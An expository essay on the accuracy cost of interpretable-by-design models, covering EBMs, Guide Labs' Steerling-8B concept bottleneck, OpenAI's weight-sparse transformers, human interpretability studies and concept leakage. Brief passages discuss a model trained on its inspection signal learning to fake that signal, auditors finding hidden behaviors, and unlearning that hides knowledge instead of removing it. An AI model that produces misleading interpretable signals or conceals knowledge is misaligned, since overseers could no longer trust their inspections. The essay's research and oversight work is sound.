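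Before pretraining, the standard choice was boosted trees, which were opaque and already outperformed EBMs, so pretraining widened an existing gap. The gap matters less than it did in chess, because a model whose AUC is 0.01 or 0.02 lower is still useful for most purposes, while a chess engine that usually loses is of little use.

A lack of named variables also can't explain the EBM's weaker results, because it had the same columns as the other models. The most likely reason is that it can only model the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, although the reason may instead be that boosted trees improve more with tuning.

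A gap in error that widens as rows are added to the same table would be more convincing evidence of the older pattern. Researchers could take tables with a million rows, train tuned EBMs and the newest opaque models on random samples of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million rows, and test them all on the same held-out data. If the EBMs' error levelled off while the opaque models kept improving, the accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model would be growing with scale, as Breiman's premise implies.

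The same benchmark should include a pretrained model that has to output one curve per input and a heat map for each important pair of inputs. If that model performed as well as TabPFN, TabPFN's current lead would come from pretraining, which readable models could also use.

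## Whether built-in transparency costs more as language models grow

Text has no named columns as tables do, so anyone who wants a readable language model has to supply the readable parts and decide how much of the network's computation they should do. Guide Labs, which sells interpretable AI, made only the last step of an 8-billion-parameter model readable and reports a small, fixed penalty. Researchers at OpenAI tried to make every connection readable in much smaller models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

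### Concept bottlenecks and Backpacks

Both designs have predecessors. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models to classify images. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have labeled, such as the color of a bird's wing, and a simple function of those concepts alone predicts the species. A person can correct a wrong concept and see the prediction change. But someone has to label the concepts in the training images, and the final prediction can't use anything the concepts leave out. Later versions loosened the bottleneck to recover accuracy, or added a channel for information that the named concepts miss.

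In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues presented Backpack language models, which give each word several vectors, roughly one for each sense. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the vectors for the preceding words. People can read and edit the senses, but an opaque network computes the weights. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 124 million.

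### How Steerling-8B scores a word

Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, is a much larger concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues, who built it, first needed a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the roughly 500 million tags into 33,732 named concepts. These range from broad topics to tones such as sarcasm. A second model then labeled about 11 billion passages of training text with them. (In a small study, people rated the names at least as highly as names that people had written.)

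Like other language models, Steerling turns the text at each position into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. A final layer converts h into a score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Between the two, Guide Labs inserted a concept module that splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- **k** is the named part. Each named concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a learned vector, and k is the sum of the vectors weighted by their activations.
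- **u** is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers during training.
- **ε** is the residual, meaning whatever the concepts fail to account for.

The final layer is linear, so the logit for a token y splits the same way:

logit(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

W(y) is the final layer's vector for that token, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at each position.

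Suppose Steerling has to fill the gap in "The doctor prescribed ___". Each concept's contribution to a candidate token is its activation multiplied by how strongly its vector favors that token.

| Part | "antibiotics" | "aspirin" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept: bacterial infection | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 |
| Named concept: formal medical writing | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |
| One discovered concept | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 |
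| Residual | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Logit** | **6.0** | **4.0** |

A logit lead of 2.0 makes "antibiotics" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "aspirin". If a user sets only "bacterial infection" to zero, the logits become 2.4 for "antibiotics" and 3.1 for "aspirin", which makes "aspirin" about twice as likely.

The concepts supply 5.3 of the 6.0 points for "antibiotics", or 88%. Madsen and colleagues also measured an average share of 88% in Steerling before training it to follow instructions. The measure combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the 88% comes from concepts whose meaning people fixed in advance.

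### What stays opaque

The concept module comes after the main network, or backbone, which does nearly all the computation and is as hard to interpret as any other. A model trained on records like the pneumonia data, in which asthma looked protective, might recommend sending an asthma patient home, and the concept module might show that a "low medical risk" concept was responsible. Steerling can also estimate which words in the prompt mattered, so a doctor might see that "asthma" was one of them. But the steps from asthma to low risk would be hidden in the backbone, with no asthma curve to delete. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

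The residual, ε, is a less obvious limit. Because it is whatever remains after subtracting the concepts, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. After training, the final layer receives exactly what it would have received without the module. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state the same way with any vectors, and the sum would be just as exact. Transparency therefore depends on whether training makes the concepts account for most of the prediction and match their names. Guide Labs encourages this with extra training goals and by randomly deleting some of the residual during training.

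Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual from a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, so that predictions had to go through the concepts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, its accuracy leveled off at about 31%, against 36% with the residual. Guessing gets 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's lead over guessing. They kept the residual, partly because they did not know how the loss in accuracy would grow with scale.

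Breiman's premise is about what a model loses by being transparent. In an earlier company post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called interpretability "a fixed tax" and described a design whose final layer received only concepts. The larger study from 2026 tests a design in which information can bypass the concepts.

### The scaling study

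Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept module. One kind generates text from left to right, as most chatbots do. The other kind, diffusion models such as Steerling, starts with a block of blanks and fills them in any order. For each of four compute budgets, the researchers trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted a power law, in which the lowest loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. In a separate fit, they estimated the loss that models would approach with unlimited size and data.

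| Model family | Exponent (90% interval) | Drop in loss from 10 times the compute | Estimated floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left to right, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

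Taken literally, the table is better than a fixed cost. The readable models improve faster, so they would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

Madsen and colleagues don't believe that readable models actually gain more from scale. The concept library was the same size in every model, so it made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest ones, which had backbones of about 10 million parameters. Those models did badly because the library took up most of their capacity. As the backbone grew, the library's share shrank, reaching about 4% at 8 billion parameters. The fading handicap made the readable models appear to improve unusually fast.

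This explanation also removes much of the evidence for a constant gap between transparent and opaque models. If the handicap distorted the slopes, they can't show whether the gap would otherwise be constant, shrinking or slowly growing. The study's summary describes a small, fixed offset in the exponents, but two power laws with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart. The estimated floors are also too uncertain to settle the question, since the interval for readable diffusion models runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

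The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list also span less than the three orders of magnitude they describe. The budgets for the readable models run from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 31. The ordinary models' budgets stop at 10^20, so the direct comparison covers roughly a factor of ten. Steerling itself used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep.

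As the model grows, the module's share of parameters falls only if the concept library stays the same size. In the largest configuration listed for the study, the module adds about 310 million parameters to a backbone of 5.7 billion. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, and with one million named concepts the module would be larger than the backbone.

### Steerling against its forecast and its peers

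Madsen and colleagues used only the smaller readable diffusion models to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling. The actual loss was 2.72. A simpler straight-line forecast gave 2.25, which was much further off. A forecast as close as the first is useful to anyone planning a larger readable model. But it compares Steerling with smaller models of the same kind, so it doesn't show how much transparency worsened Steerling's performance. To measure that, Guide Labs would have needed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

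The comparison with other companies' models is a rough substitute. The table gives average scores before and after training to follow instructions, on two different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
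| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling and average 57.8. Steerling scores about 11% lower, which is respectable for the compute it used. After instruction training, which produces the version most people would use, it is 26% behind. Some of the gap has nothing to do with transparency. Madsen and colleagues attribute a fall in general knowledge to an overly aggressive training schedule, and weak mathematics and code scores to too little of both in the training data. The other models also differ in data and methods, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the loss caused by the concept module.

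### Does the model become easier to read?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the bolder claim that readable models become more interpretable as they grow. In both families, larger budgets improved all four of the company's measures. The models detected the labeled concepts more accurately, kept named and discovered concepts more separate, and routed more of each prediction through concepts. The words each concept favored also matched its name better.

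More parameters mainly improved how well concepts were detected and separated, while more data mainly improved how well they matched their names. This counts against the common expectation that larger networks always mix concepts together more, at least in the part that Guide Labs trained to keep them separate.

Steerling's results were mixed relative to the forecasts. Concepts accounted for 88% of its predictions rather than the expected 92%. Guide Labs reports that named and discovered concepts overlapped less than predicted, which is true of the fit that uses compute alone. The more detailed fit, which uses model size and data separately and matches the smaller models better, predicted an overlap score of 0.62, where lower is better. The actual score was 1.55, considerably worse than that forecast, and instruction training raised it to 2.86.

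### Training on the labels

A LessWrong user raised a more basic objection in *Steerling-8B*, a short post about the model's release. Guide Labs trains the model to make its concept activations match the labels. AI safety researchers sometimes call this kind of training, where developers train a model on the same signal they use to inspect it, "the most forbidden technique". The model may then learn to produce the right signal while making its decisions some other way.

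In the model from Madsen and colleagues' paper, concept activations feed directly into the logits, so they do affect the output. But they concede that a concept may not mean what its name says. For example, a "sports" concept might also carry information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. Still, a language model acting as judge rated the match between concepts' names and the words they favor at an average of 3.7 out of 5, even though the first and longest stage of training did not specify which words a concept should promote.

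Two of their experiments suggest the worry is still reasonable. During training, they often replaced the model's predicted activations with the correct labels to stop it from using the concepts for something else. When they phased this out early in a smaller model, the judge's rating settled near 2.6 instead of 3.7, while the model's performance stayed the same. So the network can perform equally well with concepts that don't match their names, and the usual training objective doesn't favor ones that do.

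The other experiment tried to steer Steerling by pushing its hidden state toward a chosen concept. After the first stage of training, this made the concept appear in the text more often but made the writing worse, and naming the concept in the prompt gave a better balance. Less common concepts were a particular problem, and roughly a third never activated however hard the researchers pushed. They say this was because the model had never encountered such pushes in training. They then trained it to respond to them and to produce each concept's typical words, and steering improved. That makes Steerling more controllable, but success on a skill that Guide Labs trained directly is weaker evidence that the concepts already matched their names.

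### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Gao, Meng and colleagues cited earlier for their test of intrinsic interpretability, tried instead to make the network's internal workings understandable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and seems to contribute to many unrelated tasks. The OpenAI team trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of these connections) to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

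No one specifies in advance which concepts these models use. The hope is that if each neuron has only a few connections, the model will have too few to spread one concept over many neurons, so each concept will end up in one place.

To test this, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the team disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

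The clearest circuit closes a quotation. Python accepts single or double quotes around a piece of text, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit works like this:

1. An early layer reads the opening mark and sets two values. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it works as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
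2. At the place where the text should end, an attention head (a component that fetches information from earlier tokens) uses the detector to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the recorded type to the current position.
4. The final layer turns a positive value into a double quote and a negative one into a single quote.

The whole mechanism needs only nine connections, and the researchers could draw it in full. Steerling's concept module, by contrast, might show that a "Python syntax" concept made the double quote more likely, but not how the model stored which quotation mark came first.

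By reading another circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted a fault that they then confirmed by testing, which is what supporters of the safety argument want from transparency. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, a model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging the opening brackets over all the text so far. This should fail on long lists, because more text lowers the average. In a simplified version, one opening bracket among 20 tokens averages 0.05 and two average 0.1, but two among 200 average only 0.01, so the model can mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

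But these were the easy cases, and each of the three circuits the team examined by hand took about a day's work. The team could only partly explain one of them, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. The average circuit size across 20 small tasks is also weak evidence of how a model would write a whole program.

### The price of reading every connection

Making a model sparser without enlarging it worsens its predictions. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits easier to read, but the team has so far found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

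Part of the extra compute comes from hardware, as Hooker's argument would suggest. Graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. On one common chip, the units that multiply blocks are about 16 times faster than the other units. But Gao and colleagues argue that better chips could not close the gap completely, because a chip that has to route each weight separately needs more space for wiring.

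In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers say they will probably never be able to train frontier models this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpreted model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020. Even that would take a lot of compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a model that needed 100 to 1,000 times as many would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. By comparison, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Better data and training methods since 2020 would reduce the figure, but the project would still compete for compute with a company's main products.

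The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type of quote. The method could therefore help researchers inspect opaque models for narrow behaviors such as deception. That use would be closer to post-hoc interpretability than to transparency by design.

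A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether people could understand individual weights without first choosing a task. It examined OpenAI's sparse code model, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. This makes it more likely that people could eventually understand a sparse model part by part. However, the study doesn't address the disadvantages of making models sparse, and all the models were tiny by current standards.

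### The missing comparison

The two designs suggest that the penalty for transparency depends heavily on how much of the computation must be readable. Guide Labs leaves the backbone unchanged and lets some information bypass the concepts, so a small penalty is not surprising. OpenAI constrains every weight, and its penalty is large. Neither has measured whether the penalty for a strict design grows with scale, as Sutton and Breiman's arguments imply it should.

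The cheapest useful step would be to train a twin of Steerling without the concept module, on the same data and with the same compute. Steerling's main training run took about three weeks on 320 graphics chips, which a large AI company could easily afford to repeat. To find a trend, researchers would need matched models at several budgets, such as 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations. At each budget they could train four versions:

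- an ordinary model
- a model with the concept module and the residual
- a model with the concept module but no residual
- a model with the module and the residual, but with the concept labels shuffled so that they no longer describe the text

The concept library should grow with the backbone, so that it isn't too large for the smallest models again. The researchers should also report how many times more compute a readable model needs to match an ordinary model's loss, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. On the fitted curve for ordinary diffusion models, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 21% more compute.

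If the version without a residual needed, say, twice the compute at every budget, the claim of a fixed overhead would hold for a real bottleneck, and Breiman's premise would look wrong for language. If it instead needed twice the compute at 10^20 operations and ten times as much at 10^23, developers of the largest models would have little reason to adopt it. The shuffled version would test the LessWrong objection. If it sent as much of its predictions through "concepts" as the properly labeled model did, a high concept share would not be evidence that the concepts have meaning.

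Weight-sparse models need a similar test, using the same 20 tasks at 10 million, 100 million and a billion nonzero weights. If the compute penalty stayed near 1,000-fold and the circuits stayed small, the extra compute would be large but predictable, and a laboratory could decide to spend it on one carefully studied model. If the circuits for closing a quotation or counting brackets grew as the models improved, spending more would not produce a readable model.

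## Whether people understand models that are transparent by design

The drawbacks of a transparent model are only worth accepting if people understand it better than an opaque one. Experiments suggest that they do when the model is very small, but even then it may not help them in the way designers expect. In the best-known study, people who saw a model's formula were better at guessing its predictions but usually worse at correcting its mistakes.

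### House prices with and without the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The model used either just those two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

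In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, so the formula passed a test of what Lipton calls simulatability. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature version as a black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate than they were.

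The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, as if they were worth as much there as in a family home. People who saw the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed most of the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were busy with the formula overlooked the apartment itself. The eight-feature formula fits this explanation, because the people who saw it in the first two experiments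 made the worst guesses and the worst price estimates, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a few dollars, so doctors or engineers might do better. The researchers themselves used the formula to find the model's weakness. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much each bathroom added to the model's predicted price, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Similarly, Caruana's team found errors in the pneumonia model by studying its graphs, not while treating a patient. Transparency may therefore be more useful to someone who audits a model before its release than to someone who judges individual predictions.

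### How understanding changes as rules pile up

People also take longer to use a set of if-then rules as it grows. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that almost every kind of added complexity slowed people down, and that extra lines and new intermediate concepts had a much bigger effect than repeating the same variables. An intermediate concept is a term that the rules define once and then reuse, such as "frail" for "over 80 or underweight". *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) points out that these concepts can shorten the rules but give the reader another idea to remember.

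*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes experiments by Isaac Lage and colleagues in which the size of the rules and repeated terms influenced people's accuracy and confidence as well as their speed. It also reports that Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people interpret separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. The three rules that matched COMPAS form an if-then-else list, so the last one applies only to people whom the first two did not cover. That is easy to remember with three rules, but a reader applying the 300th rule in a longer list would have to know that none of the previous 299 applied.

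These results fit the prediction, drawn earlier from Sutton and Breiman, that a model accurate enough for a hard task will be too big for people to understand. The models studied were too small to test that prediction directly.

### What "wing color" can hide

Good names make a large model easier to read only if its variables mean what their names suggest. For example, a network might score a photo of a bird from 0 to 1 for "red wing", then predict the species from this and similar scores. It could give one red-winged species 0.91 and another 0.97. A reader would take both scores to mean "yes", but the network can also use the difference between them to tell the species apart. This is called concept leakage, and it may also affect Steerling.

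*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses artificial datasets to demonstrate the problem. The concepts in these datasets contain no information about the right answer, yet a model with decimal scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, its accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should have. But rounding doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), even random yes-or-no concepts sometimes captured a surprising amount of information about the data.

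In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage in the standard test for these models, 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. They first trained classifiers on the concepts a human annotator had marked for each photo. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%. The annotations contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict limit on the accuracy possible from the concepts alone, but the concepts probably can't explain the difference by themselves.

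One cause is that researchers usually give every photo of a species the same concept labels, such as "red wing", by majority vote, even if the wing is out of view. A network that recognizes the species can therefore get "red wing" right without looking at a wing. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that scores each concept from one small patch of the photo, so they could see which patch it used. When they trained it on the usual labels, it used a patch near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because it often used the head instead. When they trained it on labels for individual photos, it used a patch near the correct part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts.

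They also blurred the body part a concept describes and measured the effect on a popular design called a concept embedding model. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, about twice the effect of blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and someone watching the "wing color" score would have had little idea why.

Limiting a network to small patches reduced the leakage, but species could then be identified from the concept scores with 43% accuracy, down from 72%. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model whose list omits scales will struggle to recognize reptiles unless it can get that information some other way. With suitable training, a model with leakage can still improve its answer when a person corrects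 a concept.

This is a good defense of leakage as a way to keep accuracy, but it gives up part of the purpose of naming the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that nobody can fully reconstruct a model's reasoning from an incomplete list of concepts, and says this is true even without leakage. Leakage can also interfere with corrections. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) found that its measures of leakage strongly predicted how models behaved when people changed the concepts.

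### Guide Labs' test of its concept names

A language model wrote the names of Steerling's concepts, and Madsen and colleagues wanted to know whether those names described anything people would recognize. They sampled 100 concepts from across the library and listed the words unusually common in text with each one. Nine annotators, who saw only these words, wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly it formed a single concept.

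Annotators gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 55% of responses and a 3 in 27%. In the other 17%, they found the concept incoherent or noisy. Their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which means that differences between the concepts accounted for about 43% of the variation in ratings. Most of the rest came from annotators rating the same concept differently.

Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

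| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

People could therefore tell good names from near misses, and they slightly preferred the language model's names to their colleagues'. Madsen and colleagues say the study supports their method of naming concepts but doesn't confirm that every name is correct. Some concepts needed expertise that the annotators may have lacked, and the annotators judged names against lists of words instead of full documents.

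The study also tested the library, not Steerling, so it doesn't show that Steerling uses a concept in the way the concept's name suggests. No one tried to predict Steerling's next word or catch an error by looking at its active concepts, as participants did with the models in the house-price experiments.

### Reading ordinary networks neuron by neuron

If people could understand a network after ordinary training, they would have less reason to design one to be transparent. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that understanding ordinarily trained networks is much easier than most researchers believe. Its author, Cammarata, works at the interpretability company Goodfire and calls the argument a working hypothesis.

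Its best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. One neuron responds mainly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The percentage depends on how many of these weak responses are counted and what qualifies as a single job.

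In a more detailed test of the idea, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related 35-billion-parameter model. Using only a neuron's description, a second AI model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

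*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or less of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model seems confusing because it responds to both a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John.

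These findings make ordinary networks look more readable than they did a few years ago, but a convincing description of a network isn't enough to show that it is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The 90% figure would be stronger evidence if the same audit found far fewer clear jobs in an untrained copy of the model.

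### Why readable parts may not make a readable whole

Even if most neurons have clear functions, a large model uses a great many of them at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their loss could rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If people understood 97% of those 286,000 neurons, each token would still depend on more than 8,000 that they didn't understand.

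The connections between a model's parts are a separate problem. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer model with only 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between parts that are easier to read, such as word pieces and learned features. This took about 331 million connections.

Many of these connections are accidental. The model has thousands of parts, but they are all connected through the same 256 numbers, so strengthening one connection also changes others. The strongest direct connection from the word piece "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next piece, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this one, so a person who started with the largest weights would be studying a connection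 that has little effect on the model's predictions.

Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect barely worsened the model's predictions. About 100 million connections remained, even though the model is thousands of times smaller than Steerling. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of parts would need far fewer connections, but they have not found one.

Making a network sparse during training doesn't necessarily solve this either. Turner and colleagues cite Drori, who replicated OpenAI's weight-sparse method and found that the small, readable circuits can misrepresent how the model computes its answer.

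### Explaining a decision and ruling out a behavior

The kind of understanding a model allows matters for safety. A doctor may only want to know why one patient got a high score. An auditor may want to understand the whole model. Someone making a safety case usually needs to show that the model will never do some particular thing, whatever the input.

| Model | Size | Explain one decision | Understand the whole | Rule out a behavior |
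|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-lesion card | 3 inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia model | 56 graphs | Yes | Yes, with expert study | Yes, for simple limits on its output |
| Readmission model | 4,456 terms | Yes, mostly from the largest terms | No | Yes, for simple limits, using a computer |
| OpenAI's sparse models | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Only on some narrow tasks | No | No |
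| Steerling | 8 billion parameters | Partly | No | No |
| Ordinary models read by neuron | 8 to 35 billion parameters in these studies | Partly | No | No |

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that reading neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had altered. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. But finding one hidden behavior doesn't show that there are no others. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters recalls that an original hope for interpretability research was to anticipate problems before anyone saw them in use. A description of a neuron based on ordinary text may leave out what the neuron does on the rare input that matters.

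A person does not always need to understand a whole model to rule something out. The terms of the readmission model add up, so a computer could find the largest value of each and prove that no patient's score will exceed their total. The limit might be too loose to be useful, but it would hold for every possible patient. In a language model, the effect of one neuron can depend on thousands of others, so even a correct description of every neuron would not be enough to prove a limit on what they could do together.

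## Whether opaque models can write transparent ones

Expert systems were limited mainly by the work of writing their rules by hand. Language models can now write rules, programs and proofs quickly. If that removes the obstacle, people could get readable software from AI systems whose own workings they still can't read. So far this has worked best for mathematics and for games with written rules, where a computer can check the result with little computation.

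### From proposal to check

The scheme has five steps:

1. People write a specification of what they want.
2. An opaque model proposes a program, a probability model or a proof.
3. A checker accepts or rejects the proposal. A proof has to pass a proof checker, while a model of the world has to predict recorded data correctly.
4. If the checker rejects the proposal, the opaque model sees the reason and tries again.
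5. People review the specification, and also the program or model if it is short enough.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that calculates the dose of a drug from a patient's weight. The drug comes in 50 mg tablets, and the specification allows at most 15 mg per kilogram and never more than 1,000 mg. The model first proposes a program that multiplies the weight by 15 and rounds to the nearest tablet. The checker rejects it with the counterexample of a 22 kg child, who may have at most 330 mg but would be given 350 mg.

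The model then rounds down instead, caps the dose at 1,000 mg and adds a proof. The proof works because rounding down never raises a number and a capped number never exceeds its cap. The checker accepts the program for every possible weight, including untested ones.

But a program that always gives 0 mg would also pass. A careful reviewer would therefore require the dose to fall short of the limit by less than 50 mg. The reviewer might still forget about units. If a nurse enters a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, as 44, the program gives 650 mg instead of 300 mg. The proof remains valid because it doesn't cover whether the number entered is the child's weight in kilograms.

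### Games written as code

A code world model is a program that predicts what each action will do. *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, by Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote such programs for ten games, four of them invented for the study. For each game, Gemini received the written rules and records of five matches. It wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move and the end of the game. Software turned the records into tests and sent any failures back to Gemini.

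A conventional planner then used the finished program to look ahead, running 1,000 simulations before each move. In nine of the ten games, the planner beat or matched Gemini when Gemini chose moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, it played about as well as a planner that had the real rules.

Breiman's premise seemed to imply that a readable program would do worse on a hard task than the network that wrote it. These programs did better than the networks, but only with help from search. The rules of a board game are also short, even when good play is hard to describe. People can read the rules in the program, but the rules don't explain why the planner chooses one move over another.

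The method did poorly on gin rummy, which has hidden cards and several stages of scoring. After 500 requests to Gemini, the program still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong. The method needed only about four requests for a simplified version of poker.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested more directly whether writing a program helps. It used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to work out the rules by playing. One version of the agent kept notes in ordinary text. Another had to write a program, simplify it repeatedly and check that it reproduced everything the agent had seen so far. Both could run code at any time. The score depends on how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it took compared with people.

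| Model and reasoning effort | Score with text notes | Score with checked program | Tokens used, relative to text notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 39.2 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 53.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 65.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 74.8 | 3.3 times |

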